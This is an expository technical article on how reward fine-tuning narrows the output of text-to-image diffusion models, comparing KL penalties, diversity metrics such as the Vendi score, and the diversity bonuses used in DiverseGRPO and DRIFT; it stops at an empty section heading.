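# Diversity bonuses and set-level rewards in the fine-tuning of diffusion models

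## How reward fine-tuning narrows what an image generator produces

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt and a sample of random noise into an image. The noise differs each time, so one prompt can produce many images, such as the same astronaut seen from the left, from behind, on the moon or in a photographer's studio. After training a generator on captioned images, developers often train it further to raise the score that a second model, the reward model, gives to its images. This further training is called reward fine-tuning, and the generator before it is called the base model. The score may estimate how much people will prefer an image, or it may measure something checkable, such as whether the image shows four giraffes when the prompt asks for four.

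Reward fine-tuning raises an image generator's scores, but the generator also tends to end up producing almost the same picture every time for a given prompt. This problem can be seen in the ordinary training objective. Diversity bonuses and set-level rewards address it by rewarding variety during training. A diversity bonus is extra reward for an image that differs from the others sampled for the same prompt. A set-level reward is a score for a whole set of images that cannot be broken down into a sum of scores for each image alone.

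### From noise to image

To train a generator, developers take a real image, mix it with Gaussian noise and train a neural network to undo the mixing. In rectified flow, the recipe behind many recent generators, the mixture at noise level t is

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

where x₀ is the clean image, x₁ is pure noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. Generation runs the other way. It starts from fresh noise at t = 1, moves a short distance against the predicted direction, and repeats until t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that appears in many of the experiments on this subject, takes 40 such steps by default. Older diffusion models use a different mixture and a network that predicts the noise itself, but Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, show that after some rescaling both families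 follow one rule: the next image is the current image plus the network's output times the size of the step.

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) shows that early denoising steps determine which of the broad possibilities, or modes, an image will fall into, while later steps add fine detail. Much of the composition is settled before anything is recognisable. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of the early steps by generating images that shared a path up to a certain step and then diverged. They found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity.

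### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

A reward model scores only the finished image, which does not show how to adjust the dozens of denoising steps that produced it. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method for doing this, called DDPO, which treats each denoising step as a decision. At each step, the model is given the prompt, the step number and the partly denoised image, and its action is to produce the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals r(x₀, c), the score of the finished image x₀ for prompt c.

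The gain from this is practical. Nobody can cheaply compute the probability that a diffusion model will produce a particular finished image. A single step, though, is a draw from a Gaussian distribution whose centre the network supplies, so its probability is easy to write down. A policy gradient, the standard tool for this kind of problem, then raises the probability of each step in proportion to the reward at the end:

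gradient = average over sampled images of Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c)

Each step in generating an image is credited with the finished image's score, so a high score makes every step more likely, including the early ones that happened to fix the camera angle. The procedure scores each image alone and maximises the average reward over prompts and images.

Flow models posed an obstacle because their path is deterministic once the starting noise is drawn, which leaves no step probabilities to raise. Two methods from May 2025, DanceGRPO and *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), got around this by adding fresh noise at every step and correcting the direction of travel to keep the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. Flow-GRPO also uses only 10 steps in training and keeps the full 40 for actual use. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes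 explosive growth in follow-up work since mid-2025, extending to video, speech and 3D generation.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, came from the training of language models. For each prompt the model samples a group of G images, and each image receives an advantage, the number that says how strongly the update makes that image more or less likely:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

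If four images have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A difference in reward too small for a person to care about can therefore change the model as much as a large one.

The rest of the algorithm mostly serves to keep training stable. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the probability of a step. When the model trains only on images it has just produced, clipping has no effect, and *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that GRPO then reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty. DanceGRPO starts all the images in a group from the same noise, which affects variety because the images then differ only through the randomness added during generation. Xue and colleagues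 chose this because separate starting noise led to unstable training and reward hacking (high scores without real quality) in video generation.

### The KL penalty and the distribution it aims at

The KL penalty is the usual brake. It charges the model for moving away from the base model, and its weight is β. For a fixed prompt, write p(x) for the probability that the tuned model produces image x and p_base(x) for the base model's probability. The objective is

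J = Σ p(x)·r(x) − β · Σ p(x)·log( p(x) / p_base(x) )

where the second sum is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model.

The distribution that maximises J has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a multiplier μ for that constraint, differentiate with respect to p(x) and set the result to zero:

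r(x) − β·( log( p(x) / p_base(x) ) + 1 ) + μ = 0

Solving for p(x), and collecting everything that does not depend on the image into one constant Z, gives

p(x) = p_base(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

The optimum is therefore the base model's distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward. The normalizing constant Z cancels in the ratio of any two images' probabilities, so the odds of image A over image B are the base model's odds times exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

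Suppose the base model is equally likely to draw a prompt in two compositions, a front view whose images all score 0.9 and a side view whose images all score 0.8. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 1 and the odds favor the front view by about 2.7 to 1, so the side view still appears in roughly 27% of images. With β = 0.01, the exponent is 10 and the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so in practice a user will never see a side view. The images and the reward model are the same in both cases, and only β differs.

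As β shrinks further, the odds in favour of the best image over any other grow without limit, and in the limit that image has all the probability, a distribution called a Dirac delta. Jena and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training with no penalty at all, and argue that maximising expected reward leads to this collapse whatever the reward is. The paper introducing DRaFT, a method that passes the gradient of the reward straight back through the denoising steps, had instead attributed this sort of collapse to deficiencies in the reward models. I think Jena and colleagues' argument is hard to refute, because even a flawless reward model would score some image highest. It also implies that switching between policy gradients and DRaFT would not prevent the collapse.

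For any β above zero, the formula leaves some probability on every image that the base model can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. Strictly, it is one, but a type of image that appears once in 22,000 samples is unlikely to reach a user who asks for eight. Two compositions with equal rewards keep their base-model odds relative to each other, so training does not widen the gap between them, but a composition that was rare to begin with stays rare. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that the reward, the base model, and the type and strength of the penalty together define the distribution that training aims at, and that common settings define a concentrated one. On that view, a narrow generator can result from optimisation working as specified.

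GRPO narrows the output somewhat more than expected from the formula, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. This makes the effective penalty on the raw score β times that standard deviation, so the penalty shrinks as the group's scores converge.

The formula also depends on the model being able to represent any distribution, which real networks cannot do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the effect of this limit on toy text models that choose each symbol based on the previous one. Across eight random base models, training with β = 0.02 produced outputs that passed a yes-or-no reward an average of 99.6% of the time. The output distribution ended 0.70 from its target, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, although another model of the same kind could have come within 0.36. Image generators are far more flexible,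 so these numbers do not apply to them, but the experiment shows that training can end further from its target than the model's own limits require.

### How a composition disappears while the score improves

The optimum describes where training is heading. DiverseGRPO describes the journey, with an equation that biologists use for competing species. Divide the images for a prompt into K visual modes, say front views, side views and close-ups. Let wₖ be the share of images that fall into mode k, and Rₖ the average reward within it. The expected reward is then Σ wₖRₖ, and the shares change as

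dwₖ/dt = wₖ · ( Rₖ − Σⱼ wⱼRⱼ )

This is the replicator equation. A mode's share of the output grows if its average reward is above the current overall average and shrinks if it is below. As the higher-reward modes grow, the overall average rises, so a mode that was once above it can fall below it. Eventually only the mode with the highest average reward remains.

The log-odds of mode A over mode B grow at the constant rate R_A − R_B. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and equal starting shares, the odds are 2.7 to 1 at time 10 and 22,000 to 1 at time 100. These figures match the earlier ones because, in this idealised picture, stopping at time t gives the same distribution as training to the end with β = 1/t.

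Real training can be harsher. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out the exact dynamics for a model that has one adjustable number per outcome and turns those numbers into probabilities. They find

d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the reward of outcome i minus the current average. The extra factors of p make popularity itself an advantage. Say three compositions have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.82, so the two good ones both stand 0.08 above it. But the first gets a push of 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.040 and the second only 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024, and the first pulls ahead of an equally good rival for as long as the model still produces anything worse. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable with or without a KL penalty. That overstates it, since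 a penalty with fixed β changes the objective and gives it an optimum that keeps every outcome. Neither equation is exact for a neural network in any case, because its parameters are shared between all compositions and all prompts.

Neither equation measures a loss of variety. The reward r(x₀, c) depends only on one image and one prompt, so a side view gets the same reward whether the other images in the group are all side views or all front views. If the last side view in a group scores exactly the group's mean, its advantage is zero, and the update does nothing to preserve side views. In the two-composition example, the average reward rises from 0.85 when both views are equally common to 0.9 once the side view has disappeared, so the training curve improves as variety is lost.

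The two 2025 methods may differ on whether to keep the KL penalty because benchmarks that score pictures one by one don't measure how much the pictures vary. Xue and colleagues omit the penalty by default because they saw minimal differences in performance without it. When Liu and colleagues removed it in the Flow-GRPO experiments while training on PickScore, a model of human preference, image quality also held up, but different seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

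### Why the penalty's pull fades

On paper the KL penalty should bring a vanishing composition back. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, the paper that introduces the method DRIFT, write the gradient of the penalised objective in a form that shows what goes wrong:

gradient = average over the tuned model's images of ∇ log p(x) · ( r(x) − β·log( p(x) / p_base(x) ) )

The term with β acts as a correction to the reward. Suppose the side view made up half of the base model's images and now makes up one in a thousand. The logarithm is about −6.2, so at β = 0.1 a side view earns an extra 0.62, easily enough to overcome its deficit of 0.1. (At β = 0.01 it earns 0.062, which is not enough.)

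The average covers only images that the tuned model currently produces, so the correction applies only when the model samples a side view. With groups of 24, that happens in about one group in 42, and in the others the update contains no information about side views. Once the model stops sampling a region, nothing pulls it back, however large the correction would have been. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise explains that this direction of the KL divergence penalises the model only where the model itself places probability. Liu and colleagues add that training can drive the model into regions where the base model has little coverage and regularises weakly, and that small discrepancies accumulate over the denoising steps. They note that the fading signal agrees with observations in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*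 (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

The penalty is also weakest at the start of generation. In Flow-GRPO it is the squared difference between the two models' predictions, divided by the variance of the added noise, which is largest then. With that paper's noise schedule, the penalty for a given change in the network's output is proportional to (1 − t)/t. It is therefore 81 times smaller at t = 0.9, when the picture is mostly noise, than at t = 0.1. Liu and colleagues criticize this in the DiverseGRPO paper because the early steps determine most of the variety.

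### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Everything so far concerns within-prompt variety, which is the difference between images that a model makes for the same prompt from different noise. Across-prompt variety is the difference between images for different prompts. A generator that memorised one picture for each of a thousand prompts would have no within-prompt variety but plenty of across-prompt variety, so it would score well on a measurement that pooled all thousand pictures.

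Jena and colleagues give a clear example of within-prompt loss. They generated six images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, using the same six seeds before and after fine-tuning on PickScore, and the tuned model lost the variation in pose and background. Across-prompt loss is more like a single style appearing on every prompt. Xue and colleagues report that training only on HPS-v2.1, another preference model, tends to give images an unnatural "oily" look, which can appear on every prompt while poses and viewpoints still vary. The distinction matters for the remedies because a bonus that compares an image with others in its group only compares images made for the same prompt. If they all share one style, the bonus does not specifically reward departing from it.

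### The competing remedies

Some remedies, including DiverseGRPO and DRIFT, reward each image for differing from the others in its group, so a composition receives a higher reward the rarer it is. Set-level rewards score the group as a whole. A related approach compares the generated set with a collection of reference images that already has the desired variety. Before GRPO was applied to image generation, *Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* had already included social diversity among its training rewards, along with human preference and composition. The opposing view is that the base model already has the variety, so it is better to stay close to that model by improving the penalty for departing from it or by stopping training sooner.

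GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, so a score shared by every image in the group cancels out. A set-level reward therefore needs some care to ensure that it credits the images that supply the variety. It is also unclear whether a bonus preserves more variety than a well-chosen β or an earlier stop would at the same reward, though experiments can at least partly answer this. Most bonuses measure difference through an embedding, the vector that an image encoder assigns to a picture, so they don't reward differences that leave the vector unchanged. The model may also earn the bonus by changing colours and textures while keeping the subject, pose and layout the same.

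## Ways to put a number on the variety of a set of images

Diversity bonuses and set-level rewards usually start from the pairwise similarities between images in a group. For a group of G images, these form a G × G matrix K, where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between the embeddings of images i and j. Identical images have a similarity of 1, so the diagonal of K is all ones. A common choice is cosine similarity, the inner product of two embeddings after scaling each to length one. The distance between images i and j is then 1 − Kᵢⱼ.

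There are several ways to reduce this matrix to a single number, and they differ even on whether duplicates are acceptable. For example, suppose set A has four images, made up of two different images that each appear twice. The two images have orthogonal embeddings, so the similarity is 1 between copies and 0 otherwise. Set B has four different images, and any two of them have similarity 1/3. Someone who asked for four pictures would presumably prefer set B, since half of set A is redundant.

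### Mean distance, nearest sibling and cluster size

The simplest score is the mean pairwise distance:

D = 2/(G(G − 1)) · Σ (1 − Kᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Set A has six pairs of images, two at distance 0 and four at distance 1, so the mean distance is 0.67. In set B all six distances are 2/3, so the mean is also 0.67. A reward based on mean distance therefore does not penalize duplicates as long as the clusters are far apart.

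The two sets tie because D depends only on the squared length of the sum of the embeddings, which is 8 for both. With cosine similarity, this squared length equals the sum of the entries of K. D is largest when the embeddings sum to zero. Two opposite vectors, each used twice, sum to zero just as four vectors spread evenly in space do, so a group of four can reach the maximum with only two distinct images.

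In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2023) found the same problem in real data. They compared molecule generators using 2,500 samples from each and a version of mean distance that is standard in that field. This measure ranked a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical generator, among the most diverse because its molecules were dissimilar on average. But the model's output also contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, and the Vendi score, defined below, ranked it last. Mean distance also levels off quickly as the number of types grows. If m orthogonal types of image are equally common, this version equals 1 − 1/m, so going from four types to eight raises it only from 0.75 to 0.875.

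The exact tie depends on measuring distance as 1 − Kᵢⱼ. With the straight-line distance between the embeddings, √(2 − 2Kᵢⱼ), set B scores 1.15 and set A scores 0.94, which is still 82% of set B's score.

A stricter alternative compares each image only with the sibling it most resembles:

Nᵢ = the smallest value of 1 − Kᵢⱼ over all j ≠ i

Set A's average nearest-sibling distance is 0 because every image in it has an exact copy, while set B's is 0.67. The drawback is that four copies of a single picture also score 0, so set A gets no credit for its second composition. An image with a duplicate earns no bonus, however far it is from the rest of the group. If a model that usually draws front views produces one side view in a group, that image earns a large bonus, but two identical side views would earn none.

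Cluster-size rarity sorts the group into clusters of similar images and gives each image a reward of 1/n, where n is the number of images in its cluster. The rewards sum to the number of clusters. Suppose two images share a cluster when their similarity is at least 0.5. Set A then has two clusters and each image gets 1/2, while set B has four clusters and each image gets 1. If the threshold drops to 0.3, all of set B falls into one cluster, each of its images gets 1/4, and set A has the higher total. Differences between images in the same cluster don't affect the reward. Friedman and Dieng similarly criticize older diversity measures that need a similarity threshold or a grid of bins, because somebody has to choose the threshold or the bin size.

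All three scores are quick to compute. A group of 24 images has 276 pairs, and comparing the vectors in each pair takes almost no time next to generating the images.

### The determinantal score

The determinant of K depends on all the images together. It equals the squared volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are the embeddings. For two images with similarity s, it is 1 − s², which is 1 when the embeddings are orthogonal and 0 when they are identical. With more images, it is also 0 if one embedding is a linear combination of the others, even when no two images are alike.

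This use of the determinant comes from determinantal point processes. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) describes them as probabilistic models of repulsion that arise in quantum physics and random matrix theory. A determinantal point process picks a random subset S of a collection with probability proportional to det(K_S), where K_S contains only the rows and columns of K for the items in S. Subsets of similar items span little volume, so the process rarely picks them. Kulesza and Taskar apply these processes to tasks such as choosing varied search results and selecting sentences for a summary.

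The plain determinant makes a poor reward because a single duplicate sets it to zero and sends its logarithm to minus infinity. A group with one repeated image would score as badly as a group with nothing else in it. The usual repair is to add the identity matrix I:

determinantal score = log det(K + I)

Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag (2025), in *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization*, use this form to reward a language model for writing varied prompts for a video generator, and add I to avoid singular matrices. The determinant det(K + I) equals the sum of det(K_S) over every subset S, counting the empty subset as 1, and dividing by it turns those determinants into probabilities. In set A, the empty subset contributes 1, the four single images contribute 4, and the four pairs of different images contribute another 4. Every other subset contains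 a duplicate and contributes nothing. The total is 9, and the score is its logarithm, 2.20. In set B, every subset contributes, so the total is 13.89 and the score is 2.63.

Redundant images bring diminishing returns. If k is the list of similarities between a new image and those already in S, adding the new image raises the score by

gain = log( 2 − kᵀ(K_S + I)⁻¹k )

An image orthogonal to everything in the set S adds log 2, or 0.69. In a series of identical images, the first adds 0.69 and the next three add 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22. Adding more images to S can lower the gain from a given new image but can never raise it. In Kazimi and colleagues' setting, the first prompt that calls for a dolly shot (a moving camera) gains more than later prompts that call for one.

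Because I is added, a copy still raises the score. This matters less in a group of fixed size, where each copy takes the place of an image that could have been new. Four copies of one picture score 1.61, and replacing one of them with an orthogonal image raises the score to 2.08. For a group of G images, the score ranges from log(G + 1) if they are identical to G·log 2 if they are orthogonal. That is 1.61 to 2.77 for four images and 3.22 to 16.64 for 24, so a bonus weight λ tuned for one group size may be wrong for another.

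### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng took the idea for their score from ecology, where researchers measure a population's diversity by the effective number of species in it. Ten species in equal numbers count as ten, while a population dominated by one species counts as little more than one. Images don't come labelled with species, so the Vendi score uses the eigenvalues of K/G instead. If these are e₁, …, e_G, then

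Vendi score = exp( −Σ eᵢ·log eᵢ )

The eigenvalues are never negative and sum to 1, so they can be treated like the shares of G species. The score ranges from 1 for identical images to G for orthogonal ones. For set A, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. For set B, they are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the score is √12, or about 3.46.

Duplicates count as a single item with a larger share. If a sample has 90 copies of one image and 10 of another that is orthogonal to the first, it scores 1.38, the same as two items with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The score therefore falls as a composition becomes rare, well before it disappears.

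The Vendi score does not have diminishing returns. In a set of four copies of one picture, replacing three of them one at a time with new orthogonal images raises the score from 1 to 1.75, 2.83 and then 4, so each replacement adds more than the one before. The logarithm of the score rises by 0.56, 0.48 and 0.35. The logarithm is therefore the better choice when the main aim is to reward the first departure from a collapsed group.

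Computing the eigenvalues takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of images. According to Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, this generally limits evaluations to about 20,000 images. For a training group the cost is negligible, and so is that of the determinant, which grows at the same rate. There is also a cheaper relative, the Rényi kernel entropy score or RKE, which Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, set out alongside the Vendi score:

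RKE = 1 / Σ eᵢ² = G² / Σ Kᵢⱼ², with the second sum over all entries of K

RKE needs no eigenvalues, and its compute grows only with the square of the number of images. Like mean distance, it uses only pairs of images, yet it tells the two sets apart, giving 2 for set A and 3 for set B. Because RKE squares the similarities, one identical pair lowers the score more than several mildly similar pairs. The weakness of mean distance therefore comes from averaging the unsquared similarities, and a pairwise reward can avoid it while still using little compute.

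The table adds the two extremes, four copies of one image and four orthogonal images.

| Score | Four copies | Set A | Set B | Four orthogonal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Mean nearest-sibling distance | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Number of clusters (threshold 0.5) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| log det(K + I) | 1.61 | 2.20 | 2.63 | 2.77 |
| RKE | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
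| Vendi score | 1 | 2 | 3.46 | 4 |

None of these scores measures quality. Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise can get a high Vendi score and recommend pairing it with a quality metric. In reward fine-tuning, the reward model serves as that metric.

### How the kernel changes the answer

The function that turns two embeddings into a similarity is called the kernel. Besides cosine similarity, researchers often use the Gaussian kernel:

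Kᵢⱼ = exp( −(straight-line distance)² / (2σ²) )

The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two embeddings must be before they count as different. With the embeddings scaled to length one and σ = 0.5, the recomputed Vendi scores are 2.00 for set A and 3.97 for set B, close to a plain count of the distinct images. The scores fall to 1.87 and 2.88 at σ = 1, and to 1.23 and 1.31 at σ = 3, where both sets look almost uniform.

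A narrow bandwidth is also risky in training. Suppose four pictures are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between any two. The cosine kernel gives them a Vendi score of 1.22, which seems about right, but a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.1 gives them 4.00. A model trained on the Gaussian score could get the full bonus for tiny differences and would have no incentive to change the composition. Friedman and Dieng warn more generally that a similarity function makes every set look diverse if it is too sensitive and uniform if it is not sensitive enough.

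No single bandwidth σ suits every encoder, because the right value depends on the scale of the embeddings. Ospanov and Farnia used 0.6 for text, 4 for video and 35 for photographs of faces. A Vendi score is therefore hard to interpret without its kernel, bandwidth and encoder, and comparisons between scores computed with different settings mean little.

### Estimating variety from a small group

A training group is a small sample of the images the model could produce for a prompt. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) proves that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the number of independent samples grows, so small samples understate the model's variety on average. Ordinary entropy has the same bias. For r possible outcomes and a large sample of size n, the entropy of the observed frequencies is on average about (r − 1)/(2n)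 below the true entropy, because some outcomes turn up too rarely or not at all.

The effect is severe with four images. Suppose a generator draws a prompt in eight orthogonal compositions, all equally likely. Its true Vendi score is 8, but a group of four can't score above 4 and averages 3.21. If training then removes half of the compositions, the true score drops to 4, but the group average drops only to 2.59. That difference of 0.62 is smaller than the standard deviation between groups, about 0.72, so a single group is poor evidence of the loss. With 24 images, the approximate formula puts the original generator's score at roughly 6.9, much closer to the true 8.

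Real images can need far larger samples. Ospanov and Farnia show that with a cosine kernel, the number of samples needed is on the order of the embedding's dimension. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 768-dimensional embeddings, the cosine-kernel score had nearly settled by 5,000 images, while the Gaussian-kernel score was still rising at 20,000. They propose a truncated version of the score that keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and spreads the remainder evenly over them. This version needs on the order of t samples.

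RKE behaves better because its error shrinks like 1/√n for every kernel, where n is the number of images. The quantity 1/√RKE lies between 0 and 1, and with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating it is at most √(32·log(2/δ)/n). Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 11,800 images. With 26 images the bound is above 2, so it is uninformative at the size of a training group. Actual errors may be much smaller than this worst case.

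These results matter more for measuring a model than for training it. GRPO compares images within a group, and its groups are normally the same size, so a shift that affects every group equally does no harm. The loss of resolution does affect training, because a group of four gives almost the same Vendi score whether the model has 50 compositions or 100. The theory also assumes independent samples. DanceGRPO violates this by starting every image in a group from the same noise, so each group reflects only the variety around that starting point.

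Mean pairwise distance has the advantage that its average over independent groups equals the expected distance between two random images from the model, whatever the group size. The same correction works for RKE. Farnia and colleagues give its true value as one divided by the expected squared similarity of two independent images, and leaving out the diagonal of K gives an unbiased estimate of that expectation. This estimate should be averaged over many groups before taking the reciprocal, because it is zero for a group of orthogonal images. Nearest-sibling distance errs in the opposite direction to the Vendi score. Its expected value falls as the group grows, even though the model has not changed, because every extra image is another chance of a close match.

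When the sample is small, a variety score can start close to its maximum, which leaves little room to measure improvement. In *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting*, Li, Aksan and colleagues (2026) drew 16 images per prompt or class and used a cosine kernel on features from an encoder designed to detect copied images. Four generators scored between 12.2 and 14.1 out of a possible 16 before any attempt to add variety. The paper's own sampling method raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 12.21 to 12.43, with error bars of ±0.86, so the increase could be a modest gain in variety or noise.

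Pooling images from many prompts gives a larger sample but mixes within-prompt with across-prompt variety, so a model with one fixed picture for each of ten unrelated prompts could have a Vendi score of 10. Jalali and colleagues separate the two by building a second similarity matrix for the prompts, K_T, multiplying it entry by entry with the image matrix and subtracting the entropy of the prompts:

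conditional Vendi score = exp( H(K ∘ K_T / n) − H(K_T / n) )

where H is the entropy of the eigenvalues and ∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The model with ten fixed pictures gets a conditional score of 1. The sample this requires grows with the product of the image and prompt dimensions, about 260,000 for two 512-number embeddings, which is why Jalali and colleagues also use a truncated version. Scoring each GRPO group separately and averaging over prompts avoids the problem, though the bias of the small groups remains.

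## Paying each image for differing from its siblings

GRPO needs a separate advantage for each image, so it can't use a score for the whole group directly in the update. The simplest solution is to give each image a diversity bonus based on how much it differs from its siblings, the other images sampled for the same prompt in the same training step. DiverseGRPO, DRIFT and GARDO all do this, but each measures the difference and combines it with quality in its own way.

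### The case for a reward that depends on siblings

In the DiverseGRPO paper, Liu and colleagues argue that changing the sampling procedure or the architecture is not enough to stop compositions from disappearing, and that the reward itself has to change. Their reason is the replicator equation. Each visual mode has a fixed average reward there, so the best mode keeps growing until nothing else remains. Suppose instead that a mode's reward falls as its share of the output grows. The leading mode then loses its lead at some point, and the shares settle where

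Rₖ + λ·b(wₖ)

is equal for every mode. Here b(wₖ) is the bonus for a mode with share wₖ, and λ is the weight of the bonus.

In the earlier example, front views score 0.9 and side views 0.8. DiverseGRPO uses a bonus of 1/√wₖ with a weight of 0.7. With these settings, the shares settle at about 55% front views and 45% side views, if we ignore the randomness of small groups. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 would instead leave about one side view in 22,000 images.

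A bonus can also make a rare composition common. Under a KL penalty, two equally good compositions keep the relative odds they had in the base model, whereas this bonus moves them towards equal shares. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a small demonstration, using a three-layer network trained on a mixture of Gaussian clusters. The base model gave one high-reward cluster about a tenth of the density of the others. The model collapsed with a small KL penalty, but with the paper's diversity rule alone it found all the high-reward clusters, including the rare one.

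Like the KL penalty, a diversity bonus can only act on images that the model still samples, so it has to take effect before a composition becomes very rare.

### DiverseGRPO: a bonus for small clusters

DiverseGRPO dates from December 2025 and appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026. Its bonus uses DreamSim, an image encoder tuned to match human judgments of similarity, to compute a distance dᵢⱼ for every pair of images in the group. A Gaussian kernel then turns the distances into similarities, here called affinities.

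The next step is spectral clustering. This method treats the images as points in a network, with the affinities as the strengths of the links, and divides the network where the links are weak. In practice, it rescales the affinity matrix by its row sums, computes some of the eigenvectors, and sorts the images into k clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The reward for image i is then

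Rᵢ = Qᵢ + 0.7·√(G/nᵢ)

where Qᵢ is the quality score from the reward model and nᵢ is the number of images in the same cluster as image i. In a group of 24, an image alone in its cluster has a bonus of 4.90 before weighting, while the 23 images in a single large cluster get 1.02 each. Without the square root, the lone image would get 24. Liu and colleagues use the root to moderate the bonus and keep training stable.

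The square root also makes the total bonus depend on how evenly the images are divided among clusters. With a bonus of 1/n, the total is the number of clusters, however unequal they are. DiverseGRPO's bonus averages Σ√wₖ over the group, which is 1 for a single cluster, 1.26 for two clusters split 90 to 10, and 1.41 for an even split.

The published description of the clustering seems to contain a slip. It uses the eigenvectors of the rescaled affinity matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, but the cluster structure is in the eigenvectors with the largest. The smallest would be correct for the more usual matrix, the identity minus the rescaled affinity matrix, which the training code presumably uses.

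More importantly, k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests. If k is the same for every group, it splits even a group of near-identical images into k clusters, and images in the smaller clusters receive larger bonuses for differences that may be meaningless. The method therefore works best while the group still contains distinct compositions.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the bonus with a prompt for an elephant. At training step 720, the model produced a rare side view. The clustering separated it from the other images, it received a larger bonus, and the model continued to produce side views later in training. This is one example chosen by the researchers, and the full method also restrains the early denoising steps, so the bonus may not fully explain the result.

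### DRIFT: average distance to the siblings

DRIFT does without clusters. It also uses DreamSim, and the bonus for an image is its average squared distance from its siblings:

dᵢ = 1/(G − 1) · Σ ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖², summed over all j ≠ i

where eᵢ is the embedding of image i. In the DRIFT paper, Liu and colleagues consider using the image generator's own autoencoder for the embeddings, but prefer DreamSim because the autoencoder may miss perceptual and semantic differences.

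For embeddings of length one, the squared distance equals 2(1 − Kᵢⱼ), so the group's average bonus is twice the mean pairwise distance. DRIFT therefore has the problem with duplicates described earlier. Every image in set A, with its two pairs of copies, gets a bonus of 1.33, and so does every image in set B, where all four images differ.

DRIFT clips the bonus to between 0 and a cap σ, which is set to 1 and is unrelated to the kernel's bandwidth. Liu and colleagues worry that noisy or low-quality images can be far from all the others in the embedding space and so earn large bonuses. The base models average 0.75 and 0.65 on the same distance measure, so a cap of 1 mostly affects outliers. When the cap was too small, the bonus reached it early in training and variety fell quickly. A cap of 2 controlled outliers less well. They found that the cap affected the stability of training more than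 its final result.

DRIFT then normalises quality and diversity separately:

Aᵢ = Aᵢ(quality) + λ·Aᵢ(diversity)

λ is 0.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each advantage on the right is normalized with its own mean and standard deviation, which is meant to keep the balance between quality and diversity steady when the scale of the quality reward changes during training or between reward models. However, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so a group of almost identical pictures can produce diversity advantages as large as those from a varied group.

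Two other parts of DRIFT change which images go into the update. The first, reward-concentrated sampling, generates 2G candidates per prompt and trains on only G of them. It finds the candidate whose G − 1 nearest neighbours are closest to it and keeps that candidate and those neighbours. Despite its name, the method selects images by DreamSim distance and does not use the rewards. Liu and colleagues say that it removes reward outliers that would otherwise sharpen the distribution too much. It also tends to discard the rare compositions that the bonus is supposed to reward, although their ablations show that it increases diversity. It adds 28% to the training time on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

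The second part adds Gaussian noise to the prompt's embedding during training. The noise is strongest at the start of generation, when the composition forms, and stops once t falls to 0.4. Liu and colleagues report that training with this noise increases variety even in test images generated without it, whereas adding it only at test time makes no noticeable difference.

### Does DRIFT's bonus leave the optimal policy unchanged?

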